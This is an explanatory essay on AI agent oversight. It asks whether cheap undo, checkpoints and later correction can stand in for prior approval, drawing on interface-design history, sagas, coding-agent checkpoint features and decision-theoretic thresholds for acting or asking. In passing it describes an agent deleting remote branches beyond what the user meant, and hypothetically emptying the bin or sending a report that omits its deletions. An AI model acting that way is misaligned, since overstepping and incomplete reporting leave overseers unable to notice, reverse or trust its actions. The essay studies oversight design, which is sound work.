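# Undo, cheap correction and the oversight of AI agents

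## The argument that easy reversal can replace prevention

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as editing files, running code, sending messages or making purchases, whereas an ordinary chatbot only produces text. There is no generally agreed definition, but this one is close to the working definition in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use agents built on the company's Claude models. *Designing for Doubt* (2026), a paper on when agents should hold back from acting, points out that a mistake which would be a correctable misstatement from a chatbot can become a lasting change to a record or an account when an agent makes it.

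People oversee an AI agent to keep it under their control. They set limits on it, approve its actions, watch it work, stop it, check its results and correct its mistakes. How much of this they must do in advance depends partly on how easily someone can reverse the agent's actions. If a user can undo a wrong action in seconds, it may matter less that the agent gets everything right the first time or that a person approves each step.

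Suppose a project manager asks an agent to tidy the team's shared folder and let everyone know. The agent renames sixty files to a single pattern, deletes eleven that it takes to be duplicates, and sends the team a message saying which version of each document is current. Renaming a spreadsheet may break another that draws figures from it. One of the deleted files may have contained a colleague's comments that are missing from the remaining copy. The agent may also have told the team that the wrong budget is final.

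Anthropic describes a similar real mistake, adapted from its internal incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a body of code). The agent listed the branches on the remote server, matched them against a pattern and issued a delete command. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

### Before, just before, and after

People can deal with a wrong action at three points. The earliest is before deployment, through up-front alignment, which means getting an agent to do what its users want, within proper limits. Developers pursue it mainly through training and testing. For the folder agent, it would include learning that two files with the same name may have different contents, and that "tidy" does not obviously include "delete". Training has trouble with the branches case because the request was vague, and the agent needed to know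 what one particular user meant that day.

Prior approval is a person's consent to a particular action, given just before the agent takes it. For example, a prompt lists the eleven files, and the manager clicks yes or no. This can catch a misreading of the request that no developer foresaw. But it takes up the manager's attention every time, and the manager has to judge the action from a description, before it has happened.

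Later correction means noticing a wrong action after the agent took it, reversing it and redirecting the agent. For example, a colleague finds the comments gone and restores the file from the bin, and the manager tells the agent to leave commented files alone. Interruption is partly later correction, because stopping the agent halfway through the renaming spares the remaining files, but someone still has to deal with the thirty it has already renamed.

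### From text editors to agents

The case for relying on reversal began in interface design. In *Direct Manipulation* (1983), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman tried to explain why users loved a few programs but only grudgingly accepted most. He talked to enthusiasts and examined the systems they used, including full-screen text editors, the VisiCalc spreadsheet and video games. Part of his answer was "rapid, incremental, reversible operations" whose effect the user sees at once. A writer who deletes the wrong line sees it vanish and can restore it with an undo command. A player who steers a spaceship too far left can steer it back to the right, and the game needs no error message. Shneiderman stressed that reversibility makes people worry less about making mistakes or destroying a file. He was describing successful systems, and said that each feature still needed research.

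Shneiderman combined reversibility with other properties. The steps were small, users took each step themselves, and the result appeared on the screen immediately. He also recommended preventing errors as well as making actions reversible. *The Eight Golden Rules of Interface Design*, his list for designers, dates from 1985. In its 2016 wording, "Permit easy reversal of actions" comes directly after "Prevent errors", and the rule on consistency allows a required confirmation before a delete command as a reasonable exception.

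The stronger idea, that undo should replace a check beforehand, came from critics of the confirmation box. Jef Raskin, who started the Macintosh project at Apple, argued that people who have seen "Are you sure?" a few times click OK out of habit, even when the box warns that they are about to wipe a disk. Salon described this argument and the alternative, a general undo facility, in June 2000. In *To Confirm is Useless, to Undo Divine* (2005), Platt added that he had never seen anyone read such a box, realise their mistake and click No.

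Raskin's son Aza gave the idea its best-known form in *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo* (2007), an article for the web-design magazine A List Apart. He argued that some slips will happen whatever the designer does, so programs should let people take them back, as Gmail does with the undo link it shows after deleting a message. Stronger warnings, in his view, don't solve the problem. A louder warning only makes people hurry to dismiss it, and a box that makes them type the name of the thing they are deleting, as the game Guild Wars did, draws their attention to the typing and away from the decision. He argued from habit and everyday examples, without measurements, and he was writing about people who throw away their own work.

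When people delegate work to an agent, the agent decides what to discard. Shneiderman considered this a serious problem. In *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces* (1997), he contrasted reversible, user-driven interfaces with autonomous agents, and warned that when software makes surprising changes, users may be unable to interpret what happened or restore the earlier state. Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory defended agents in a debate that she and Shneiderman published as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997). She argued that people with more work than they can handle have to delegate, and that agents are meant to act while their users do something else.

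People working on AI still adopted the principle. Shneiderman's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) lists reversible actions among its design rules for systems with high levels of both automation and human control. In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) then built undo into software for running agents based on language models. By October 2026, Safahi, a veteran of the payments industry, had published a popular version of the idea in the essay *Build the Undo First* (2026), which recommends making reversible things fast and permanent things slow.

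GoEX gives the fullest argument of these. Patil and colleagues distinguish "pre-facto validation", in which a person judges a proposed action, from "post-facto validation", in which the person judges the result. In many cases they prefer post-facto validation because people find it easier to assess outcomes than to understand code. They also doubt that training alone will remove agents' errors, since developers lack good measures of success and cannot easily predict an action's effects. They were writing in April 2024 about much less capable models, so their argument from unreliability is now somewhat weaker, but it is still hard to know what a user meant.

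Their proposal is also narrower than the slogan about warnings. Their running example is an assistant that sends a sensitive email to the wrong recipient, and they concede that an email can't be unsent after some time has passed. For such cases they rely instead on "damage confinement", which means limiting in advance how much harm the agent can do, for instance by letting it read email but not send any.

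### Five premises

Applied to some kind of action that an agent might take, the argument runs as follows.

1. Reversal restores what matters. Changing sixty file names back puts the folder more or less where it was, and a bin takes care of the deletions. The message is harder, because the manager can delete it or send a correction but colleagues will already have read it. Much hangs on "what matters" here: reversal can mean returning everything to its earlier state or only making up for the damage, and people will disagree about when making up for it is good enough. Shared work adds a trap. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested ways of recovering from agents' actions and found that restoring a saved copy of a file brought back the original text while wiping out edits that another writer had made since.

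2. Noticing and reversing errors costs less than preventing them. On the prevention side are the prompts the manager has to read, the time the agent spends waiting, and the developers' work on errors that would have done little harm. On the other side are checking the result, undoing it, doing the job again, and whatever damage occurs in between. The view that outcomes are easier to judge than proposals fits the renaming well, since a glance down the folder shows whether the new names make sense. It fits the deletions badly. A prompt that lists eleven files tells the manager more than a folder from which they have already gone.

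3. People do correct when correction is cheap. An undo button that nobody presses changes nothing, and the habit argument may cut both ways: someone who clicks OK without reading may also accept a finished job without looking at it. Anthropic offers some encouragement. New users of its coding agent, Claude Code, are more likely to approve each action in advance, while experienced users more often let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Stepping in is not yet reversing, however.

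4. They notice errors in time. The bin may keep files for thirty days, and the colleague may not open the report until next quarter. Users of a text editor rarely had this problem because the screen showed them each change as they made it. An agent does much of its work out of sight. Patil and colleagues count delayed feedback among the main difficulties: the user often sees only the downstream effects, and by then further work may rest on the mistake. Even people's own slips can be hard to trace. Aza Raskin describes deleting the wrong event from an online calendar and then not being sure what was missing.

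5. The agent does not hinder noticing or reversal. Nobody needed to state this for a word processor. An agent, on the other hand, might empty the bin as part of the tidying, or write the team a summary that leaves out the deletions, and it could do either without any aim of deceiving anyone. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, warn that the system that acted may also write the explanation and supply the validation of its own work. Researchers use the word corrigibility for an agent's disposition to accept correction and not to interfere with it.

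The conclusion is that for actions of this kind, people can relax prior approval and developers can relax some up-front alignment.

The argument needs all five premises to be true at once. Even a perfect undo can't fix an error that nobody notices, and noticing quickly doesn't help if the error was a message that has already done its damage. Most of the premises are also true only to a degree, which depends on the setting as much as on the agent. For example, a bin that keeps deleted files for thirty days serves a team that works in the folder every week far better than one that opens it twice a year.

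The word "some" in the conclusion matters too, because the agent still has to get certain things right from the start. The folder agent can be a little clumsy about file names, since a bad name takes only a moment to fix. But it must report accurately what it deleted, because people rely on that report to notice and reverse mistakes. It must also recognise that a rename can be undone and a message to the whole team can't. So the argument, where it succeeds, shifts the effort of up-front alignment from getting every small choice right to honest reporting and recognising which actions are permanent.

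### How far the conclusion reaches

The conclusion applies to classes of action, not to whole agents. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) develops this idea for AI systems that write, defend and attack software. It contrasts approving each action with authorising an envelope in advance. An envelope is a set of reversible actions with limited consequences, which the system may take on its own while a person can veto or halt it and later audits a sample. The same testing system may then run unsupervised in an isolated environment but still need explicit permission before it probes a live one. Likewise, the manager could put renaming inside the envelope, add deletion only if the bin works, and keep the message to the team outside it.

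Ghanem calls reversibility the most important criterion for drawing such lines, because it "converts an error into a cost". That cost can still be large, and the framework also weighs the severity of the harm, the urgency of the decision, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could influence the action. The framework is a reasoned proposal that is not based on an experiment. Waghmare and Sufi also decline to treat reversibility as a substitute for judging severity or authority. An agent that opens and closes a confidential salary file changes nothing in the folder, but it may still have lacked the authority to open the file.

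Reducing oversight before an agent acts also does not have to reduce oversight overall. Anthropic holds that effective oversight requires a person to be in a position to intervene when it matters, not to approve every action. Shi and DiFranzo are more worried about whether anyone will provide for such intervention. They argue that when people stop supervising each step, the work of checking moves to setting the agent's authority, keeping records while it runs, and validating and repairing the results. Of the 63 public papers and documents about agent systems they examined, 37 clearly described monitoring records and only 2 clearly described recovery. Some systems may have recovery tools that their documents leave out, but the count is still a poor sign for an argument that rests on recovery.

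Relying on reversal can also shift work to other people. In the shared folder, the manager saves the minutes that eleven approvals would have taken, but the colleague whose comments disappeared has to notice the loss, work out that an agent caused it, and find out how to restore the file.

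## What it means for an action to be reversible

People talk of undoing a mistake both when they restore a deleted file and when they send a correction. Usage in software is hardly more consistent, and *Reflections on Undo*, a study of interactive programs, concludes that there is "no common understanding or definition of undo". The first premise of the argument, that reversal restores what matters, needs a more exact definition.

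### Exact restoration

Exact restoration means returning everything the action affected to its earlier state. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for it. A full record of the earlier state must exist, such as a version history or a copy made before the action. Whoever wants to reverse the action must already be able to restore that state without another person's help. Finally, no outsider must have seen, received or acted on the changed state in the meantime.

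Each condition can fail while the other two hold. Suppose the agent tidies the manager's private notes and overwrites a file on a laptop that keeps no old versions. The manager has the right to change the file and nobody else has looked at it, but the old text no longer exists. An incomplete record causes the same problem less obviously, as when a saved copy of a report's text leaves out the comments in its margin.

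Suppose the agent changes the access settings of an archive folder and removes the manager's right to edit them. A log records exactly what the settings were, and nobody has opened the folder since. The manager still depends on someone else to reverse the change, because only an administrator can restore the settings, though this may take only one email and a day's wait.

Finally, suppose the agent makes a confidential draft public for ten minutes and a client downloads it. The old setting is on record, and the manager can restore it with a click. The folder will then look as it did before, but the client will still have the draft.

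Before the agent starts, the manager can check whether the folder has a working bin and who may restore files from it, but not whether outsiders will see a change. An action that qualifies for exact restoration at nine o'clock may therefore no longer qualify at eleven. Read literally, the condition about outsiders is also very demanding in a shared folder. A colleague who glances at the new file names has seen the changed state, even though changing the names back does that colleague no harm. It seems sensible to count only observations that leave someone knowing or doing something that matters. That requires judgement, often by the same person who wants the agent to proceed.

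### One step, one old action, or everything since

The most familiar form of undo reverses the latest action, and pressing it again reverses the one before. *User Recovery and Reversal in Interactive Systems* (Archer, Conway and Schneider, 1984) gave an influential formal model of this, which treats a session as a script of commands. The model keeps a user history of everything the user has asked for, an active script of the commands that produced the current state, and a pending script of commands waiting to run. Undoing a command takes it off the end of the active script, which leaves the system as if the user had never given it. The command can then go into the pending script in case the user wants it again.

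This works neatly when one person writes the script, but in a shared folder several people write at once, and the latest action may well be somebody else's.

Selective undo removes one old action and keeps the later ones. For example, taking a single file out of the bin leaves the sixty new file names as they are. Selective undo is harder inside a document, and Prakash and Knister (1992), who built it for group editors, describe two obstacles. First, other people's changes can move the place where the action happened. If the agent added a sentence at line 40 and a colleague has since added ten lines above it, deleting line 40 removes the wrong text. Second, if two people have interleaved their work in the same passage, undoing one person's changes without the other's may make no sense.

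Abowd and Dix (1992), in *Giving undo attention*, studied the same problem in editors that several people use at once. In their formal model, undoing one's own earlier action has a clear meaning when that action commutes with whatever came after it. Suppose an agent does *a* and a colleague then does *b*. If doing *b* first and then *a* would have given the same result, the system can treat *a* as the last action and undo it in the ordinary way, leaving *b* in place. Renaming one file and editing the text of another normally commute, but deleting a paragraph and rewording it do not.

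Restoring a checkpoint avoids these difficulties because it restores the whole saved state at once, regardless of how its parts depend on each other. For the same reason, it discards every change made since the checkpoint, including the good ones.

Suppose the system saves a checkpoint of the shared folder at nine o'clock. The agent then renames the folder's sixty files, deletes the eleven supposed duplicates, and edits the formulas in the budget spreadsheet to point to the new names. At eleven, a colleague adds the hotel costs for a conference to the budget. At three, the manager hears about the missing comments and restores the checkpoint. This returns the folder exactly to its nine o'clock state, including the comments, the old names and the old formulas, but it also erases the hotel costs added by the colleague, who may not know that an agent was ever involved.

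Ordinary undo would have done no better, because the latest change was the colleague's. Selective undo would have done much better, because the manager could take the one file out of the bin and leave everything else alone. It would work less well if the manager also wanted one spreadsheet to have its old name back. The budget's formulas now point to the new name, so restoring the old one would break them. The manager would have to undo the renaming and the formula edit together, and the formula edit is in the same file as the hotel costs.

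### Going back and putting things right

At three o'clock, the manager wants a folder with the comments, the hotel costs and working formulas. No such folder has ever existed, so no checkpoint contains it.

Abowd and Dix came to regard undo as a user's intention that the system should support, whereas earlier work had concentrated on undo as a command. *Alas I am Undone* distinguishes the effect of undo, which is to return to a previous state, from its purpose, which is to help people recover from errors. The two usually coincide for someone typing alone, which is perhaps why so few people notice the difference. But if anything worth keeping has happened since the error, returning to the earlier state discards that too.

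*Human-Computer Interaction*, a standard textbook by Dix, Finlay and colleagues, makes a related distinction between backward and forward recovery. It defines recoverability as the ability to reach a desired goal after recognising an error, and either kind of recovery meets this definition. Backward recovery reverses the effects of the error, while forward recovery accepts the current state and works from there towards the desired one. The book's example of forward recovery is someone who sneezes while building a house of cards, who cannot undo the collapse and has to rebuild from the fallen cards.

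When an agent can either return to an earlier state or carry on from its current one, returning can be the better start. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that lets a stuck agent restore its files and working context to an earlier checkpoint, while keeping a summary of what it learned from the failed attempt. They tested it on 82 engineering assignments, each with a hidden list of requirements, and compared it with agents that could only carry on. Using GPT-5.4, the agents that could only carry on completed about 62% of the assignments, although every assignment could be solved without going back. Agents that could rewind completed more, and the same was true with a smaller model. Even clearing the workspace and starting over with notes from earlier attempts worked better than carrying on, though less consistently. Repairs to flawed work presumably keep some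 of its flaws. However, these workspaces contained nobody else's work, which makes returning to an earlier state much safer.

Compensation is the form of forward recovery that matters most for agents. It is a second action that offsets the first without erasing it, such as a refund or a correction. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced a systematic version, the saga, for database transactions that last so long that they hold up everyone else who needs the same data. A saga breaks the long transaction into steps (T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on), each with a compensating step (C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on). Each step takes effect as soon as it finishes, and others can see and use the result immediately. If T₃ fails, the system compensates for the completed steps in reverse order, running C₂ and then C₁.

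Suppose a system uses a saga to book a flight, then a hotel, then a hire car. If no car is available, it cancels the hotel and then the flight, in that order because later steps often depend on earlier ones, as the hotel dates depend on the flight. *Fault Tolerance and Data Consistency Using Distributed Sagas* explains that a compensating step, such as a cancellation, undoes the original step in meaning but need not return the database to its original state. The airline may keep a fee and a record of the cancellation, and another traveller who found the flight full may already have bought a train ticket. Sagas deliberately let other people see and act on unfinished bookings, because otherwise everyone would have to wait until the whole trip was settled.

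The compensation for the agent's message about the budget is a correction. If all the readers see it before they open either file, very little has gone wrong. If one of them has already sent the wrong figures to a client, the client needs a correction too, and the manager may not know about that client. Somebody also has to know in advance what would make up for each kind of action. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agents that keep information from one session to the next, points out that designs that rely on compensation assume that the compensating steps exist and that the original state can still be reconstructed, and that this fails when an outside effect is irreversible.

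### The agent's state and the state of the world

An agent's mistake changes both the agent's own record of the task and the world outside it. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) builds a theory on this distinction in its study of users who change their minds while an agent is working. In this theory, the system can always roll back the agent's internal, or "epistemic", state (its context, beliefs and accumulated information) by deleting the later part of the text that the model works from. It can only partly undo the changes the agent has made to its environment.

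Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes: those that leave the world unchanged, such as reading a file; those with an exact inverse; those that have no exact inverse but can be compensated for; and those for which no acceptable compensation exists. They prove that once an agent has taken a compensable action that conflicts with the user's new wishes, no algorithm can avoid having to compensate for it, and that after a conflicting irreversible action, no algorithm can satisfy those wishes in full. The proof is short because each case follows from the definition of its class. The result therefore depends on sorting actions correctly, which raises the same difficulties as the shared folder. They give creating and deleting a file as an example of exact inverses. This is right for an empty file that nobody has touched, but once someone else has written in the file, deleting it destroys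 that person's text.

They also propose a number, the reversibility ratio, which describes a task before the agent begins:

ρ = (tools that change nothing + tools with an exact inverse) ÷ (all tools available for the task)

Suppose the folder agent has five tools, for listing files, reading them, renaming them, moving them to the bin and sending messages. If the bin works, four of the five qualify, so ρ is 0.8. Zhai and colleagues infer that a run of *n* actions will contain, on average, at least (1 − ρ) × *n* actions with unavoidable negative effects. Excluding formula edits and reads, the agent's job consists of 72 actions, of which sixty are renamings, eleven are deletions and one is a message. The formula predicts at least 14 such actions, but the message is the only one.

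The ratio is a fair description of how many kinds of trouble an agent can cause, but it predicts the amount of trouble poorly because it counts tools rather than actions. The inference would be sound if agents used all their tools about equally often, but they don't. An agent with the same five tools that wrote to sixty clients individually would have the same ratio and sixty messages to correct. The ratio also gives a note to a colleague the same weight as a payment.

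The theory's rule for how far to go back is more useful. When the user's wishes change, the system finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with them, keeps everything before it, and resumes from there. If the manager announces that a different budget is final, the agent can keep the sixty renamings and needs to reconsider only from the message onwards. Assuming that going further back never reduces the work of repair, resuming at this point takes the least work. Zhai and colleagues tested the rule with the model DeepSeek-V3 on three simulated office tasks of 12 to 15 steps. The results were statistically indistinguishable in quality from those of starting over, and the agents discarded about a fifteenth as many completed steps. The simulated tools were labelled with their reversibility classes, so the agents never had to work out which actions they could take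 back.

Even the claim about internal state needs qualifying. Cutting back a conversation is easy, but agents increasingly keep long-term memories as well, and Ding and colleagues note that a fact the user has deleted can remain in a summary the agent wrote before the deletion. If the manager rewinds only the conversation, to a point before the agent sent its message, the agent has no record of the message and may send it again. Ding and colleagues describe research on this danger. Requests that an agent regenerates after a restore go out as new requests, so they can repeat a payment or reuse a single-use permission unless the system has kept a record of what already happened. AgentRewind deals with part of the problem by reading the steps before the checkpoint from a log instead of running them again. But whatever the agent sent after the checkpoint has still gone out, and the agent's only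 reminder of it is the summary it wrote for itself.

The survey by Ding and colleagues divides rollback into three kinds. Internal-state rollback reverts something the agent has stored, workflow rollback compensates for a task that stopped halfway, and external-effect rollback undoes something already done in the world, such as a payment or a deletion. Of the 435 works they examined, 27 offered any rollback. None of the works from before 2025 did, and in 2026 the share was only 9.5%. They did not count the three kinds separately, but they judge external-effect rollback to be the rarest and think 27 is almost certainly too high a figure for it.

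The collection covers research on agents with lasting state and is not presented as complete. It also shows what researchers have studied, not what people can reverse in practice. Shops, for example, gave refunds long before anyone wrote a paper about agents. Still, there is least research on effects that reach other people, which cannot be undone by restoring a saved copy.

### What coding agents save and leave out

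Checkpoints are most common in coding agents, which mostly change files. *Checkpoints*, part of the manual for the coding agent Cline, recommends letting the agent work quickly and rolling back if something goes wrong, instead of reviewing every change beforehand, and says that "the cost of a mistake drops to nearly zero". After every tool use, including every command it runs, Cline saves the state of the project's files in a hidden version history, separate from the programmer's own. The claim is reasonable for mistakes that affect only those files, but restoring them does not undo a command that sends an email or changes a remote server.

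Microsoft is more careful about this in the documentation for its code editor. According to VS Code's *Review and revert agent changes*, the editor takes a snapshot of the affected files before it processes each request, and restoring a checkpoint brings back those files and the earlier chat. Restoring a checkpoint does not reverse completed terminal commands, network requests, deployments or changes to external services. For those, the guide refers users to the version-control system Git and to the external service's own recovery controls. So whether a programmer can undo an agent's change to a customer database depends on what recovery controls the people who run it have provided.

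Claude Code saves less than Cline, even on the user's own machine. Its checkpoints cover edits that the agent makes with its own file-editing tools, but not changes made by commands in the shell (the text interface through which programs run) or most edits by subagents, which are helper agents that the main one starts. This matters for a tidying job, because a coding agent would naturally rename and delete files by command. The rewind function then has no record from which to restore those files, even though they are on the user's disk and no outsider has seen them. Claude Code normally deletes a session's saved copies about 30 days after it last made one, and its documentation recommends Git for permanent history.

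Replit is a service for building and running apps. Its *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* lists the project's files, the conversation with the agent and the database contents among the things each checkpoint saves. But a rollback restores the database only if the user selects it, and it never restores the production database, which serves the app's actual users and has a separate restore procedure. Someone who accepts the default may therefore end up with last week's code and today's data, which may not have been tested together.

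Some agents make no checkpoints when a user would most need them. Tabnine's command-line agent makes a checkpoint only when it pauses to ask for approval. If the user switches approval off, in what the product calls YOLO mode, the agent makes no checkpoints, so the user also loses this way of correcting its actions later. According to Gemini CLI's *Checkpointing*, Google's equivalent makes no checkpoints until the user turns them on in a settings file.

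The products also differ in what they do with other people's later work. Replit removes every change made after the checkpoint, but the user can roll forward again if the rollback was a mistake. Tabnine reverts all the files and cannot restore only some of them. GitHub's help page for its command-line agent, Copilot CLI, describes a rewind that skips any file whose contents no longer match what the agent last wrote. This preserves the user's own edits, but it also leaves the agent's mistake in the same file, and someone has to separate the two by hand. According to a warning on the same page, however, rewinding reverts the entire workspace, including manual edits, so a reader can't tell whether those edits will survive.

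### Reversible by whom, and when

Whether one of the folder agent's eleven deletions can be reversed depends on who tries, when they try and what others have done in the meantime, even though the agent's command is the same. For the first few minutes, the manager can take the file out of the bin, which is exact restoration if nobody has used the folder since the deletion. By the afternoon, a colleague may have written a report from the remaining copy. The manager can still recover the file, but the report will lack whatever the comments would have changed. After a month the bin is empty and the manager can't recover the file, though an administrator with a backup may be able to. A contractor who can read the folder but not the bin could not have reversed the deletion at any point.

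So reversibility comes in degrees, and it depends on who is doing the reversing, when they do it, and what other people have done since. The first premise therefore holds better for some of the agent's actions than for others. It holds almost fully for the renamings, provided something recorded the old names and somebody reverses them before other work depends on the new ones. It holds for the deletions while the files are still in the bin, if the manager restores only the missing file and not the whole folder. It holds for the message only if a correction is good enough, and the message's recipients are best placed to judge that.

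## When correcting afterwards costs less than asking first

The argument's second premise is that noticing and reversing errors costs less than preventing them. Whether this is true depends on how often the agent is right, how much harm a wrong action does, and how much of that harm can be reversed. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, gives a way to weigh all three together.

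### Act, ask or do nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) set out an influential rule for software that acts on a user's behalf. Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, was responding to the debate between Shneiderman and Maes, and wanted to combine agents with direct manipulation. He called this combination mixed-initiative, meaning that the person and the software can each act, ask, interrupt or hand over control.

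His example was LookOut, a program that worked inside Microsoft's Outlook email and calendar software. When a user opened a message, LookOut used a text classifier to estimate the probability that the user would want to schedule something because of it. The classifier was trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. Depending on the probability, LookOut did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment.

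The rule for choosing between acting and doing nothing compares four outcomes, because the user either wants the action or doesn't, and the software either takes it or doesn't. Let *B* be the benefit of acting when the user wants the action, and *C* the cost of acting when the user doesn't, both measured against doing nothing. If the user wants the action with probability *p*, then acting gains *B* with probability *p* and loses *C* with probability 1 − *p*. On average it beats doing nothing when

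*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *B*)

If a wrong action does as much harm as a right one does good, the software should act whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. If the harm is nine times as large as the good, it needs to be 90% sure.

The threshold depends on the circumstances. Horvitz notes that an unwanted window is more disruptive when the user is absorbed in something else, and less disruptive on a large screen, where it covers less of the work. Doing nothing is worse when the user is in a hurry. He also shows on a graph that making a wrong action less harmful lowers the threshold. Undo is an obvious way to do this, though Horvitz doesn't use it as an example, and LookOut had something close to it. The program put its guess into a form that the user could edit, and left the user to save it. When it couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened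 the calendar at the likely week. Dealing with a wrong guess therefore took little more than a glance and a click.

### What undo does to the threshold

Suppose the folder agent is deciding whether to delete a file that looks like a duplicate. If the manager wants it gone, deleting it saves two minutes of tidying. If the file holds a colleague's comments and nobody can restore it, someone spends an hour rewriting them. With *B* = 2 and *C* = 60, the threshold is 60 ÷ 62, or about 0.97, so the agent should delete the file only if it is at least 97% sure the manager wants it gone.

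If deleted files go to a bin from which anyone can restore them in half a minute, and somebody always notices a wrong deletion and restores the file before it matters, *C* falls to 0.5 and the threshold to 0.20. Above that threshold, deleting a file saves time on average, even if the file is probably not a duplicate. At 20%, the agent makes four wrong deletions for each right one, and restoring those four files takes two minutes, the same time that the right deletion saves.

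Most of the work in this example is done by the word "always". Suppose people notice only 60% of wrong deletions in time. Then 60% of them cost half a minute and the other 40% cost the full hour:

*C* = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 60 = 24.3

The threshold is back at 0.92. The bin works as well as before, but it barely changes what the agent should do. The table shows how the threshold depends on the speed of the undo and on the detection rate, which is the share of wrong actions that people notice before the undo window closes.

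| Detection rate | Threshold if undo takes half a minute | Threshold if undo takes five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 60% | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 90% | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 99% | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.71 |

At a detection rate of 60%, an undo that takes ten times as long raises the threshold by only about a hundredth. Making the undo instantaneous would save an average of 18 seconds per wrong deletion, while raising the detection rate by one percentage point would save 36. So a developer who wants to let this agent act more freely should help people notice its mistakes before making the undo faster. The speed of the undo starts to matter when people notice nearly every error, as they do in a text editor, or when an unnoticed error does little harm. For example, a clumsy file name that nobody corrects puzzles someone for only a few seconds, so a low detection rate is tolerable.

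Noticing wrong deletions also takes time, and the manager has to check the right ones too. If checking takes time *v* per action, the threshold becomes (*C* + *v*) ÷ (*C* + *B*). Half a minute of checking per deletion raises the most favourable figure in the table from 0.20 to 0.40. That is still far below 0.97, but the saving is smaller than the speed of the undo button suggests.

Reliable reversal also makes the rule less sensitive to a bad estimate of *p*. LookOut had a narrow question to answer and a thousand labelled examples, but an agent with many kinds of tools may have no comparable basis for judging whether its user wants a particular file deleted. Suppose the agent estimates that 95% of its deletions are right, but only 85% are. If people notice 60% of the wrong ones, each deletion loses almost two minutes on average, even though the agent's estimate was well above the threshold.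 If people notice all of them, each deletion still gains about 1.6 minutes. This supports the idea that good reversal can reduce the need for some up-front alignment, since the agent need not be so well calibrated. The benefit again depends on the detection rate.

### When a question is worth the interruption

Horvitz adds a third option, asking the user first. Asking is usually worse than taking an action the user wants and better than taking one the user doesn't want. This creates two thresholds for the probability that the user wants the action. Doing nothing is best below the lower threshold, asking is best between the two, and acting is best above the higher one.

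Suppose a question takes the manager a quarter of a minute and the manager always answers correctly. Asking is then better than doing nothing when *p* exceeds 0.25 ÷ *B*, or 12.5%, and acting is better than asking when *p* exceeds 1 − 0.25 ÷ *C*. Without a bin, the agent should ask whenever its confidence is between 12.5% and 99.6%, which in practice means nearly every time. With the half-minute undo and every error noticed, it should ask only between 12.5% and 50%, and delete the file without asking above 50%.

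People don't always answer correctly, though, as the critics of the confirmation box pointed out. Let *a* be the cost of asking and *h* the share of wrong actions that the person catches when asked. A question prevents harm only if the action is wrong, which has probability 1 − *p*, and the person catches it. So asking pays, compared with going ahead, only when

(1 − *p*) × *h* × *C* > *a*

Suppose an agent is right 95% of the time, with *C* = 24.3 minutes and *a* = 0.25 minutes. If the manager reads carefully and catches 90% of the wrong deletions, each question saves an average of 0.05 × 0.9 × 24.3 = 1.09 minutes, more than four times the 0.25 minutes it takes. If the manager clicks through and catches only 14%, each question saves 0.17 minutes, which is less than it takes. Asking saves time overall only if the manager catches more than about 21% of the wrong deletions. The next section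 covers how many people catch in practice.

The formula also suggests that even careless approval can be worth having when there is no other protection. If nobody can restore the file, *C* is 60, and a manager who catches only 14% of wrong deletions still saves 0.42 minutes per question. With reliable undo and *C* = 0.5, asking even the most attentive manager saves just over a second, while the question takes fifteen seconds.

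The formula assumes that the errors people catch beforehand are a fair sample of all errors, and they may not be. Suppose approval catches exactly the 60% of wrong deletions that people would have noticed afterwards. Each of those would have taken only half a minute to restore, so asking saves less than a second on average. If approval instead catches exactly the other 40%, which nobody would have noticed, asking saves 1.2 minutes, even though it catches fewer errors. A list of the files the agent is about to delete may help people catch errors of this second kind, since the folder won't show those files afterwards.

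Recent work applies the same reasoning to agents based on language models. In *Value of Information*, for example, the agent weighs the expected benefit of each possible question against the burden of asking it, and acts when no question is worth asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) also includes later correction in the comparison. Its system, REVOIR, generates several things the user might have meant, simulates how the user would answer a question or correct a wrong response, and picks the option with the higher expected net value.

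Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested the system on ambiguous factual questions, with a language model playing the user. In one condition the system's answer ended the conversation, and in the other the user could correct it. With the largest allowance of words, allowing corrections reduced the average number of questions from 5.57 to 2.58, and questions and corrections together averaged 3.85. With the smallest allowance, questions fell from 1.94 to 1.00, but corrections brought the total to 2.24. Allowing corrections therefore consistently reduced the number of questions, but not always the number of times the user had to speak. Answers were slightly better with corrections under both allowances. A standard agent without this kind of reasoning asked more questions when corrections were possible.

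This is good evidence that software can choose sensibly between asking first and correcting afterwards, in a setting that suits correction very well. A wrong answer to a factual question changes nothing in the world, so there is nothing to restore. The simulated user also had the question's intended meaning and checked every answer against it. But when people reviewed a sample of the conversations, they found 15 unsatisfactory answers, 7 of which the simulated user had accepted.

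The burden of asking also varies. LookOut waited longer before offering help with longer messages, because users wanted time to read them, and when a user ignored its question it apologised and disappeared. When a person oversees several agents, the burden of one agent's question also depends on what the others are doing. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, separate the burden of the interruption, the time taken to answer and the delay to the task. They prove that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking earlier, because the person can answer while it carries on. But its question may hold up a more urgent one from another agent, so no rule that treats each agent separately gives the best overall result. Their method for coordinating the questions reduced the total burden by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules, in simulated cases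 where every answer was correct.

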